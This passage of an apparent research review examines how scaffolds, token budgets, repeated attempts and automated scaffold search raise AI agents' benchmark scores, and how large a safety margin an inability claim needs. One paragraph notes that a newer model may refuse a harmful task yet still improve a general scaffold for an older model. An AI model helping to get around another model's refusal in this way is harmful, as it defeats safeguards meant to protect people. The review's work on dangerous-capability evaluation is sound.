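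Errors by the grading model could inflate these gains, because each extra submission gives it another chance to mark a wrong answer correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, it passed one of the 2,186 wrong answers that the researchers rechecked. By the formula above, that error rate would add at most 0.5% over ten attempts.

The HealthBench gain is less trustworthy. On about a third of the rechecked answers, the grader's score differed from that of two stronger models by more than 0.2, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. The researchers kept the best score from each run, which favors answers that were graded too high by chance. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because scores are too high about as often as they are too low, but that would apply to a plain average, not to the best scores.

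### Reading a curve of success against tokens

McFadyen and colleagues plot most of their results as curves showing the share of tasks solved against the number of tokens used, with tokens on a logarithmic scale. A test with one fixed token budget gives a single point on the curve. If the curve is still rising there, the score understates what the model can do with more tokens. For example, a tester who stopped at FrontierMath's usual limit of one million tokens would have reported a score about 12 points lower than the same models reached with ten million.

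The study treats a curve as flat if, at the end of the tested range, it is rising by less than one point per tenfold increase.

- On Terminal-Bench, the curves of all six models were still rising at 10 million tokens.
- On the short security challenges, all ten were still rising at 50 million. On the long exercise, three of five were still rising at 100 million.
- On FrontierMath, the two oldest models flattened early, while newer ones generally kept improving.
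- On Humanity's Last Exam, no curve flattened before the usual 64,000 tokens. Without feedback, five of the six flattened before 5 million.
- SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern.
- On HealthBench, all six flattened within the usual 16,000 tokens.

A flat curve doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit, because the runs may have ended early. Without feedback, at least 92% of runs on four of the five main benchmarks ended because the model kept repeating an answer, not because it had used up its tokens. A different prompt or scaffold might have led it to try something new.

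Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, mainly because they could solve more of the tasks and solved them more consistently. The number of tasks they solved at least twice was higher on all five main benchmarks and on the short security challenges. They were also more consistent on the tasks they could solve, except on HealthBench. They used significantly fewer tokens per solved task on only four of those six benchmarks.

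Which model is better may also depend on the budget. Cole and colleagues ran six models with time limits from 1/128 of the full limit upward. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full one. The two were level at a quarter, and Fable led by 10 points at the full limit.

### One long run or several short ones

A fixed budget can be used for one long run or several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run using the full budget with ten runs using a tenth of it each, and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, though the noisy grader probably inflates the HealthBench figure. On the other three benchmarks, the gain was between 3 and 6 points. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs.

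On longer tasks, splitting the time budget between attempts can lower the score. Cole and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol either one full-length run on five engineering tasks or two runs of half the length. The full-length run beat the selected half-length run by 5.7 points when the selection was based on visible test cases, and by 3.4 points even when it was based on the hidden scores. Short runs probably work better for exam questions because a model can often reach an answer quickly. An engineering project takes longer, and each new run has to repeat the early steps.

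### Budget that agents leave unused

A larger budget helps only if the agent uses it. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro could make up to 100 searches per question on BrowseComp, but it averaged about 14 and scored 12.6%. When the scaffold showed the model its remaining budget after every tool response, its score rose to 14.6%. The margins of error on the two scores (±1.2 points each) overlap slightly, but scores rose for all three models on all three search benchmarks in the study.

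More recent agents also stop early. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to work on 222 tasks for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. When asked to work for the longest period set for each task, Claude Fable 5.1 stopped early in 89% of runs, at a median of 30% of the requested time. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of all its runs. However, in 14 of 158 runs reviewed, it appeared to finish the task and then waited.

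In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model credit for each of two research questions. Both runs ended with more than half the credit unspent, although the agent could check its balance and was encouraged to use the rest. The experts who graded the two papers rejected both.

Agents also stop early on the narrower task of fine-tuning small models. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave them ten hours, and even the best performer, GPT-5.2, left part of that time unused. According to a leaderboard note that Kirgis and colleagues cite, someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

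It isn't clear how much using the rest of the budget would have helped. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time or money would have changed their results much, because the agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach. *ResearchGym* (2026) resumed the best run on each task with 12 more hours and another $10. The results didn't improve, and the agent spent the extra time on retries.

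Cole and colleagues found a case where stopping early lowered the score. Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher on aircraft design when they told it that it had eight hours instead of four, although 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. Under the four-hour limit, it often stopped after about an hour. The agent seems to have planned its work around the stated limit, so the limit affected its score even though it never ran out of time.

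An evaluator should therefore report both the budget an agent was allowed and how much of it the agent used. If an agent stops early, it is worth stating a longer limit or prompting it to continue before treating the result as its best.

### Who can afford the gain

The formula for repeated attempts also gives the number needed for a chosen chance of success, q:

k = ln(1−q) / ln(1−p)

A 90% chance of at least one success takes 45 attempts if each has a 5% chance of succeeding, and about 2,300 if each has a 0.1% chance. At $1 per attempt, the totals are $45 and $2,300. At $100 per attempt, they are $4,500 and $230,000. An amateur could therefore afford enough attempts to get a rare success from a cheap model but not from an expensive one, while a large company or a state could afford both.

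Prices vary at least that much in practice. On the engineering tasks, one attempt cost an average of $1.37 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $234.63 with GPT-6 Astra, not counting rented hardware. Eight attempts with Fable 5.2 cost about $840 per task and raise its score from 54.6% to 68.3%, but only if the hidden grader chooses the best one. Token counts are a poor guide to these costs, since Astra used fewer than half as many tokens as Fable but cost more than twice as much per attempt.

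Checking the results can take more time and money than producing them. A computer can test thousands of software patches cheaply, but testing a laboratory procedure takes materials and perhaps days of work, so even a well-funded group may manage only a few attempts.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets instead of a single score. Results across the range show what both people with little money and a well-funded group could get from a model.

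## How the gains change with stronger models and with time after release

A scaffold that helped one model may add less to the score of a stronger successor. The older model's best score can still keep rising after release as people find better ways to run it, so evidence of one trend doesn't rule out the other. Researchers test whether stronger models gain less by running several models in the same set-ups at about the same time. Measuring how much one model gains after release requires scores for the same weights at different dates, which are much rarer.

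### Smaller gains on bug repair

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard that used the same Claude model in different scaffolds. The table shows how much three scaffolds outscored the minimal mini-SWE-agent, in logits calculated from the published scores.

| Scaffold | Model | Score in mini-SWE-agent | Gain in points | Gain in logits |
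|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 9.6 | 0.39 |
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 4.1 | 0.18 |
| OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 13.6 | 0.57 |
| OpenHands | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| "Tools" | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 10.4 | 0.43 |
| "Tools" | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 7.5 | 0.35 |
| "Tools" | Claude 4 Opus | 67.6% | 5.6 | 0.27 |

The gains from SWE-agent and OpenHands fell by more than half between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet. They also fell when measured in logits, so the stronger model's smaller room for improvement doesn't explain the whole drop. But each score comes from a single leaderboard entry, and a team may have changed its scaffold between submissions.

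Hu and colleagues also compared mini-SWE-agent with the more elaborate OpenCode on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, using five Qwen and five DeepSeek open-weight models with reasoning switched off. OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 percentage points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. That change amounts to ten tasks, so some of it could be chance. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode did little for the weakest and helped the middle ones more, but with the strongest, V4-Pro, it led by only two tasks (34.3% to 33.7%).

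A simple model shows why a gain might rise and then fall. Let a be the chance that a model can do the work a task requires, and let s be the chance that it then fails through a slip that a better scaffold would catch, such as a command that hangs. The model succeeds with probability a(1 − s) in the simple scaffold and a in the better one, so

gain = a × s

As models improve, a rises and s falls. In an invented example, a weak model with a = 10% and s = 50% gains 5 points, a mid-level model with a = 60% and s = 40% gains 24, and a strong model with a = 90% and s = 10% gains 9. The DeepSeek results follow the same pattern.

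Guo and colleagues describe how developers increasingly train models to check their own work, which is one likely reason that s falls. Hu and colleagues suspect that models have had a lot of this training on bug repair in particular, because the industry has paid so much attention to SWE-bench.

### Larger gains on longer and less familiar work

If that is right, a strong model should gain more on tasks where it still makes many slips. ProgramBench seems to be such a case. The agent must write a whole program that behaves like an existing one, which can take tens of thousands of lines of code. On a sample of 70 tasks, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. On all 200 tasks, OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max from 42.9% to 51.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 45.1% to 52.5%. On bug repair, the same two models gained 2.7 and 0.6 points from it. Weaker models also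 did not benefit on GitTaskBench, a set of 54 varied tasks that involve an existing code repository.

In ProgramBench, the agent has to learn what a program does by running it on different inputs, then write its own version. Transcripts show that in mini-SWE-agent it often ran the original too many or too few times, and that Hu and colleagues corrected this by adding file tools, planning, skills and subagents. In one attempt to copy jq, a tool for processing data files, the agent ran the original 133 times in mini-SWE-agent, and its version passed 25% of the tests. With the additions, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. On the calendar program calcurse, the same additions raised the number of runs from 3 to 45 and the pass rate from 62% to 75%.

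The stronger model also gained more on command-line tasks. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lists Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard scores for Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6. Replacing the reference scaffold, Terminus 2, with a tuned one called Terminus-KIRA raised Haiku's score from 28.3% to 33.7% and Opus's from 62.9% to 74.7%. Opus gained about twice as much in both percentage points (11.8 against 5.4) and logits (0.55 against 0.25). Developers mostly tune scaffolds on the best models they have, which may favor Opus.

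Starace had registered a prediction that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models on GAIA. With crashed attempts excluded, the gap between scaffolds did shrink as the models got stronger on the easier questions. On the harder questions, contrary to the prediction, Opus 4.7 had the largest gap of the three Claude models. This evidence is weaker because the scaffolds had unequal tools and reasoning was switched off.

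The strongest models can also gain a great deal from a change of set-up. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). These scores don't show whether a weaker model would have gained more or less, because that would require the weaker model's scores on both set-ups.

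### Tests of small models and the trouble with trends

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, looked for a trend among small models. They ran four models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion weights, small enough for one ordinary graphics card, in five scaffolds on 18 tasks. Each task required the agent to leave certain files on disk, which a program then graded.

Mingbird, the paper's own scaffold, had the highest average score at every model size. On a scale from 0 to 1, its lead ranged from 0.075 over the best rival to 0.819 over the worst. Much of the difference came from runs that produced none of the required files. This happened in 127 of 357 usable runs, and 85 of those 127 ended as if they had succeeded. The share of such runs was 6% with Mingbird and 69% with mini-SWE-agent.

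Mingbird is built around a set of checks that stop the model from finishing too early, but switching them off made no clear difference to the average score at any model size. Removing a simple rule that blocks repeated actions had a much larger effect, lowering the smallest model's score by 0.411 and leaving 8 of the 18 tasks without any files.

Wang and Huang conclude that their data can't show whether scaffolds matter more or less as models grow, because the answer depends on which results one includes:

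- None of the small models could reliably use mini-SWE-agent's format, so its scores stayed near the bottom. As models improved in the other scaffolds, the gap between best and worst grew.
- Mingbird and goose, another scaffold, both got full marks on 8 of the 18 tasks with the largest model. They couldn't differ on those tasks, which made the gap look smaller.
- The 3.7-billion-weight model came from a different family and may have been weaker than its size suggests. Including it produced a peak in the middle.

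Similar problems could affect the larger studies. The gap between two scaffolds will shrink if the tasks become easy for both, and grow if the weaker scaffold never worked properly. Neither change would measure how much a better scaffold helps on tasks that are difficult but achievable, as tasks in tests for dangerous capabilities usually are.

### The same model at different dates

The ideal way to measure how much a model gains after release would be to keep its weights fixed and test it every few months with the best methods then available. No one seems to have published such a series of tests. The closest substitutes are leaderboards that list the same model with several scaffolds.

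OpenAI reported in August 2024 that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite with an early scaffold that retrieved relevant files for it, and 28.3% with a newer scaffold called CodeR. SWE-bench Lite came out in March 2024, so the two results are at most about five months apart.

Codesota's *Terminal-Bench* has more recent scores. It copies the top of the official Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard from April 27, 2026, and gives the month of each submission. The page lists 152 tasks instead of the correct 89, but its Opus 4.6 scores match those in Lee and colleagues' table for every scaffold both list except ForgeCode.

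The table compares an earlier and a later score for each model. The Terminal-Bench scores are the best up to each month.

| Model and benchmark | Earlier score | Later score | Months between | Points per month | Logits per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, SWE-bench Lite | 2.7% | 28.3% | at most 5 | at least 5.1 | at least 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | 33% | 62.2% | unknown | unknown | unknown |
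| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 74.8% (February) | 80.2% (March) | 1 | 5.4 | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 74.7% (February) | 79.8% (March) | 1 | 5.1 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without ForgeCode | 74.7% (February) | 75.3% (March) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 77.3% (February) | 78.4% (March) | 1 | 1.1 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 63.1% (December) | 63.1% (April) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
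| GPT-5.2, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 64.9% (December) | 64.9% (April) | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The rates range from zero to more than five points a month, but the highest ones are not very reliable. GPT-4's rate depends on a very weak starting score of 2.7%. In the same month that SWE-bench Lite came out, SWE-agent solved 12.47% of the full benchmark, which is harder, so much of GPT-4's gain may have been available from the start with a better interface. The rate also depends on the start date. Measured from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the same gain is about 1.5 points, or 0.16 logits, a month.

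The Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores come from a 2025 forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues, which Starace cites. The gap of 29.2 points, or 1.21 logits, is between low and high elicitation, not between an earlier and a later date. If it had built up over six months, the rate would be about 5 points a month, and over a year, half that. Anthropic also released two sets of weights under the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, so scores under that name may come from different models.

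Opus 4.6's rise of 5.1 points depends on ForgeCode. Without ForgeCode, the best score for Opus 4.6 rose by 0.6 points, far less than the margin of error. Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce ForgeCode's score from its public code and suspect it relied on unpublished components. The April copy of the leaderboard has three ForgeCode entries in its top six. A later top ten in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* has none, although all three had scored higher than its tenth-place entry, so the organizers probably removed them.

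That leaves Gemini 3.1 Pro as the clearest 2026 case of improvement after the first month. Even its rate is approximate, because two submissions in neighboring months could be anywhere from a day to eight weeks apart. Its best score didn't change in April, so the rate falls to 2.7 points a month when averaged over two months.

The zeros for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are just as hard to interpret. Scaffold developers usually move on when a better model comes out, so perhaps nobody tried the newer scaffolds with the older models. Someone who has only an older model, for example because its weights are public, has more reason to keep improving it than a company competing for first place does.

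Scores usually differed much more between scaffolds within a single month than they changed between months. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 scored between 62.9% and 74.7% in six scaffolds, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored between 64.7% and 77.3% in four. A tester who used only the reference scaffold on this benchmark would therefore have missed about 12 points already available from other scaffolds, and usually far fewer that became available later.

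### What else changes between two scores

*Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) examined 147 entries on two SWE-bench leaderboards and found the design of many scaffolds unclear, because submitters don't have to document it in detail. A new entry's higher score might come from more attempts, a second model or more computation per step, which would still be a real gain for the user but not a new idea.

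Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page warns that some agent programs fix or adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways that an evaluator can't correct. Two entries with the same model may therefore differ in reasoning effort as well as in tools and prompts. Epoch AI also significantly upgraded its own scaffold for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so scores from before and after that date are not directly comparable.

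Scores can also change because the benchmark's tasks change. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of its 89 tasks, some of which had outdated dependencies, too little computing power or instructions that didn't match the tests. The score for Claude Code with Opus 4.6 rose by 12.1%. That is about 7 points if the rise is relative to the 58.0% in Lee and colleagues' table, or about 12 if it is in percentage points. Either way, the fixes raised the score by more than most of the monthly changes above, with the same model and agent program.

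Tuning on the test inflates the later scores. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has no hidden tasks, and Lee and colleagues describe repeated tuning on the public ones as standard practice. With more than a hundred entries, the top score is probably also partly due to luck. A new user with different tasks should expect a smaller gain.

### The gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds

The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 trends report covers a longer period. It tracks the gap on SWE-bench between the strongest model in a simple ReAct scaffold and the strongest agent that used an outside developer's scaffold. The gap was largest in late 2024, when scaffolding gave "an almost 40% increase in average success rate", and the most recent tests showed signs that it was narrowing.

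The report doesn't specify whether "almost 40%" means percentage points or a relative increase. If the best agent solved about 62% of tasks, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with high elicitation, the simple scaffold would have solved about 22% under the first reading and 44% under the second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score with low elicitation was 33%, halfway between the two, so it doesn't show which reading is correct. The figure is best read as a peak gap of between 18 and 40 points.

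The Institute is cautious about interpreting the narrowing. Scaffolds may have become less useful, or the benchmark may have become too easy to show a difference. A third possibility is that developers need time to adapt their scaffolds. A new model can run in a simple loop on its first day, but tuning an elaborate scaffold for it may take weeks. If models come out faster, the gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds will appear to narrow even if the eventual gain from elaborate ones is as large as before.

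The Institute also observed that new models in a simple scaffold had not matched the previous generation's best agent in the past. That was changing by mid-2025. Claude 4 Opus scored 67.6% in the simple scaffold mini-SWE-agent, slightly more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored in any of the three elaborate scaffolds that Hu and colleagues list.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, however, the gap was still large in 2026. For each of four models, the table compares the reference scaffold, Terminus 2, with the best other scaffold, excluding ForgeCode. The Terminus 2 scores for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 come from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, an independent test from June, and the other scores come from the official leaderboard.

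| Model | Terminus 2 | Best other scaffold | Gap in points | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.9% | 75.3% | 12.4 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% | 78.4% | 13.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.5% | 80.2% | 11.7 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.2% | 84.7% | 11.5 | 0.71 |

The gap between developers' own scaffolds and Terminus 2 hardly changed as the models improved. On the original Terminal-Bench tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 9 points higher in OpenAI's scaffold than in Terminus 2. On the leaderboard for the repaired version, that gap is 5.2 points, so part of the original gap comes from faulty tasks or from differences between testers. For Claude Fable 5, the gap between Claude Code and Terminus 2 on the same leaderboard is 2.7 points.

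Gaps this small on an easy benchmark could be larger on harder tasks. When Terminal-Bench introduced version 3.0, Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on the old tasks and by 12.7 on the new ones. The lead also grew in logits, from about 0.32 to 0.65, so even a scale that stretches scores near 100% didn't fully correct for the easy tasks. This comparison is between two models, but the gap between two scaffolds could grow in the same way. On Terminal-Bench 4, for example, Opus 5 scored 27 points higher in one scaffold than in another.

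### An attempt to forecast the trend

In a write-up for SaferAI, which works on quantitative risk assessment for AI, Eli and Joel extended the survey by Davidson and colleagues and tried to estimate how fast compute-equivalent gains from enhancements grow. They were mainly concerned with models whose weights are public, stolen or leaked, because a risk assessment of such a model has to cover what people will later add to it.

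They called their estimates very rough and warned that the work involved a good deal of guesswork. Their main conclusion was that the existing data weren't good enough and that someone needed to run experiments. Evidence was missing on how enhancements combine and on how much they help with dangerous tasks. A compute-equivalent gain for an average task doesn't show how much a person could improve a model's ability to do something specific, such as break into a computer network.

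The survey's estimates also came from different models on different tests, so any trend over time is hard to identify. The 2026 leaderboards are better because they show the same model on the same tasks. But they cover only a few months per model, and developers lose interest in a model around the time a longer series would become useful.

A better experiment would be fairly simple but expensive. A research group could keep several models of different strengths and retest them every few months on hidden tasks, using the best public methods and a fixed budget. The results would show how the gains change with model strength and with time after release. Models with public weights suit this best, since a company may stop offering an older model at any time.

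### Automated search for better scaffolds

People built most of these scaffolds by hand, but AI agents can also build them, which could make improvements arrive much sooner after a model's release. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, 2024) describes an AI agent that programs new agents, and several more systems followed in 2026.

In Lee and colleagues' system, Meta-Harness, a coding agent (Claude Code with Opus 4.6) has access to a folder containing the code, scores and transcripts of every scaffold tried so far. The agent looks for why attempts failed and writes new scaffolds. The system tests them, adds the results to the folder and starts again. A typical run tries about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds and takes a few hours. Lee and colleagues think this approach became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents got much better.

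Meta-Harness's gains on new data varied. On three text classification tasks, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 48.6% accuracy with its scaffold, compared with 40.9% with the best scaffold built by people. On 200 new olympiad-level math problems, its method of finding similar solved problems and showing them to the model added an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which were not used in Meta-Harness's search. Ordinary keyword search alone added 3.4 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, its scaffold scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6, 1.7 points above Terminus-KIRA. That difference is within the margin of error, and Meta-Harness's search used the same 89 tasks as the final test.

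*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reviews another system that improved results by an average of 14.5% across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, including 44% for a small Qwen model on simulated household tasks. In a different system it reviews, each model made completely different changes to the same starting scaffold, so the search may have to be repeated for each model. However, according to a study cited in *SoL-Pi* (2026), gains on held-out tasks were limited, and results look too good when the search and the test share tasks.

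In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) gave five models a simple scaffold for another model and a limited number of trial runs to improve it. The five models had no access to the final test tasks. The score is the share of earlier failures that the new scaffold removed, so a score of 0.6 means that a system that had solved 40% of tasks now solves 76%. The table shows results when all five worked in the same coding scaffold, OpenCode.

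| Model that improved the scaffold | Office documents | Web research | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The starting scaffolds were deliberately basic, so these gains are larger than one would expect from improving a good scaffold. The model doing the work also made a big difference. Opus 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on all three sets of tasks, and Sol did better than Terra.

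An older model can improve after release without any change to its weights, because a newer model can write a better scaffold for it. Most people with access to both would use the newer model instead. Someone with a harmful purpose might not be able to, because the newer model may refuse the harmful task but still improve a general-purpose scaffold for the older one. Automated scaffold search also helps evaluators, who can run it before release and find in a few hours some of the improvements that outsiders would otherwise find later.

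A higher score after such a search can mean that the model solves new tasks, or only that it solves the same ones more reliably. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) distinguished these possibilities by allowing up to 128 attempts at each task. On LawBench, where a model has to name the criminal charges that fit a case, Meta-Harness raised GPT-OSS-20B's single-attempt success rate by 25.1 points, putting the model 16.1 points ahead of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B in a simple scaffold. With 64 attempts per task, the gain shrank to 3 points, and the larger model led 60% to 56%. For someone who can make many attempts and recognize a correct answer, this scaffold would add very little.

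The same was true of hard questions on HotpotQA. Given 128 attempts, Qwen3-8B correctly answered 70.7% of them in the original scaffold and between 70.7% and 73.2% in two optimized ones. Qwen3-32B reached 78.0% in the original. But on hard tasks in AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps, the optimized scaffolds raised the share the model could solve from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%. The same model also reached 92.1% without the optimized scaffolds when it was set to reason harder.

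Scaffolds seem most likely to make new tasks solvable when they help the model get information it lacks. One HotpotQA question depended on facts about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold repeated the question as its second search and never found the right page in 128 attempts. The optimized scaffold searched for the producer, George Litto, by name. It found the page on 125 attempts and answered correctly on 122.

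## How large a safety margin an inability claim needs

An inability claim holds only if the model's score would stay below the dangerous level after two additions, one for good methods that the testers missed and one for methods that people find later:

s + g + f < T

The safety margin is T − s, where T is the dangerous level and s is the measured score. It has to be larger than g + f, where g is the elicitation gap and f is how much new methods will add to the score while the claim has to hold.

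Every term on the left is uncertain. If a model solves 20 of 100 tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be as high as 28%. An average of past gains isn't enough for g and f, because the actual gain would exceed the average in about half of cases. A developer that wants at most one in twenty of its claims to be wrong needs values for g and f that actual gains exceed at most one time in twenty. Nobody has retested the same models often enough to estimate those values.

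### How long the claim has to hold

When a model runs only on its developer's servers, f covers the time until the developer has finished the next round of tests and acted on the results. According to METR, the developer may keep improving its own system during that time, and malicious or reckless outsiders may improve it too, particularly if they have stolen the weights. Developers can't withdraw a stolen copy, so a short horizon is justified only if their security is good.

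Once a model's weights are released, no later test can end the period that f has to cover. People can keep copies for as long as the model is useful to them, which means f must include everything they find in that time. They can also change the weights. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, gives fine-tuning as an example of what evaluators should try if the weights will be released.

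The longer an inability claim has to hold, the larger its safety margin must be. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that new methods add 0.1 logits a month and the danger level is 50%. The measured score then has to be below 43% if the next test is three months away, below 35% if it is six months away, and below 8% for a model that people will use for two years. The uneven changes on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard suggest that real gains are unlikely to be this steady.

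One argument for a shorter horizon is that an old model adds little risk once better models are freely available. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company consider what other public models can do when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. That may be reasonable, but it replaces the inability claim with a claim that releasing the model changes little even if it has the ability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry.

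### A worked example with a danger level of 50%

Two gains from earlier tests give a rough idea of how large g + f is. METR raised GPT-4's score from 30% to 38% by working on its scaffold, a gain of 0.36 logits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation, a gain of 1.21 logits.

Suppose that one of these gains carried over in full to a dangerous task with a danger level of 50%. The logit of 50% is zero, so the measured score has to be at least 0.36 or 1.21 logits below zero:

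1/(1 + e^0.36) ≈ 41%

1/(1 + e^1.21) ≈ 23%

A model that scored 20% would rise to about 26% with the smaller gain and 46% with the larger one. Both scores are below the danger level, but the second is only 4 points below it. If the model had solved 20 of 100 tasks but its true success rate was 28%, the larger gain would take it to 57%, which is above the danger level.

METR's margin of error allows a gain of up to about 16 points. A gain that large, from 30% to 46%, is 0.69 logits and would lower the limit from 41% to 33%.

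The next table gives the highest safe score for three danger levels, with the same gains measured first in logits and then in percentage points.

| Danger level | 0.36 logits | 8 points | 1.21 logits | 29.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 2% | 3% | none |
| 50% | 41% | 42% | 23% | 21% |
| 80% | 74% | 72% | 54% | 51% |

Measuring the gain in percentage points or logits makes little difference at a 50% threshold, because both gains took place near the middle of the scale, but it matters at 10%. Allowing for a fixed gain of 29.2 points would then fail every model, including one that never succeeds, while the logit calculation would pass a model scoring just under 3%. Logits keep the predicted score between 0% and 100%, but gains near the bottom of the scale may not follow them.

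Neither measured gain matches g or f exactly. METR's changes included some that a careful tester would have tried anyway, and the Claude scores are undated. Using one gain for g and the other for f would give 1.57 logits and a limit of 17%, but would probably count some improvements twice.

### Why a gain may not carry over to a dangerous task

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that a gain on one kind of task predicts the gain on another. The larger figure comes from repairing Python projects, and the smaller one from a mixture of ordinary computer work and question answering. In the first version of SkillsBench, curated skills added 4.5 points in software engineering but 51.9 in healthcare. An evaluator who based the margin on the software engineering gain would set it far too low for a task where skills help as much as they did in healthcare.

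METR's choice of tasks may have made the gain it measured look too large. It kept some groups of tasks only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had solved at least one task in the group, and differences between agents show up most clearly on tasks that are neither trivial nor impossible. Developers may also have optimized their models less for dangerous skills, which could have the opposite effect, and METR's data can't show which effect is larger.

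Gains measured on short tasks can also understate gains on long ones. Suppose a harmful project has five stages, each with an independent 60% chance of success. The chance of completing all five is 0.6^5, or about 8%. If a better scaffold adds 0.36 logits to each stage, the chance per stage rises to 68% and the chance of completing the project rises to 15%. That is a gain of 0.72 logits on the whole project, twice the gain on each stage. If the scaffold instead adds 1.21 logits to each stage, the project succeeds 40% of the time. Someone who measured the 1.21 logits on short tasks and added it directly to the project's 8% would predict only 22%.

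The error can also go the other way. A scaffold may not help with a stage that depends on scarce materials or manual laboratory skill, and that stage will limit the whole project however much the others improve.

Evaluators could avoid much of this guesswork by retesting older models with new methods on the proxy tasks themselves. They would still have to assume that the next year and the next model will be similar, but they would be assuming less than if they treated bug repair as a guide to every dangerous skill.

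### Why a score near zero says little about distance

A score of zero is compatible with very different distances from the danger level. If a model fails 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be about 3%, or it could be 0.01%. On the logit scale, 3% is about 3.5 below a danger level of 50%, and 0.01% is about 9.2 below it.

More failed attempts lower the highest plausible success rate, to about 0.3% after 1,000 failures and no successes. But this limit applies only to the set-up that the evaluators tested. Someone may later remove an obstacle that blocks every attempt, as written instructions did for the SkillsBench task on hedge funds' filings.

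Evaluators can learn more from partial results than from an overall score. If they score each stage separately, they can see whether the model fails at the first stage or only at the last. They can also test easier versions of the task, on which the model sometimes succeeds. If a model does well on everything except one replaceable step, a claim that it can't do the task needs a wide margin, even if its overall score is zero.

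### What the companies' frameworks and other guidance ask for

Developers set out their danger levels in published safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, most of which define dangerous capabilities and check test results against them. The table covers three of these policies, in the versions the companies were using in the second half of 2026, as well as the EU's code for general-purpose AI and METR's own advice. The Anthropic row refers to the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

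| Text | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | A "strong argument" that the model won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. No numerical margin. A new Risk Report every three to six months. |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Tests with the most capable settings, the best scaffolds available and almost no refusals. The result counts as a lower bound, and the company reassesses its tests as methods improve. |
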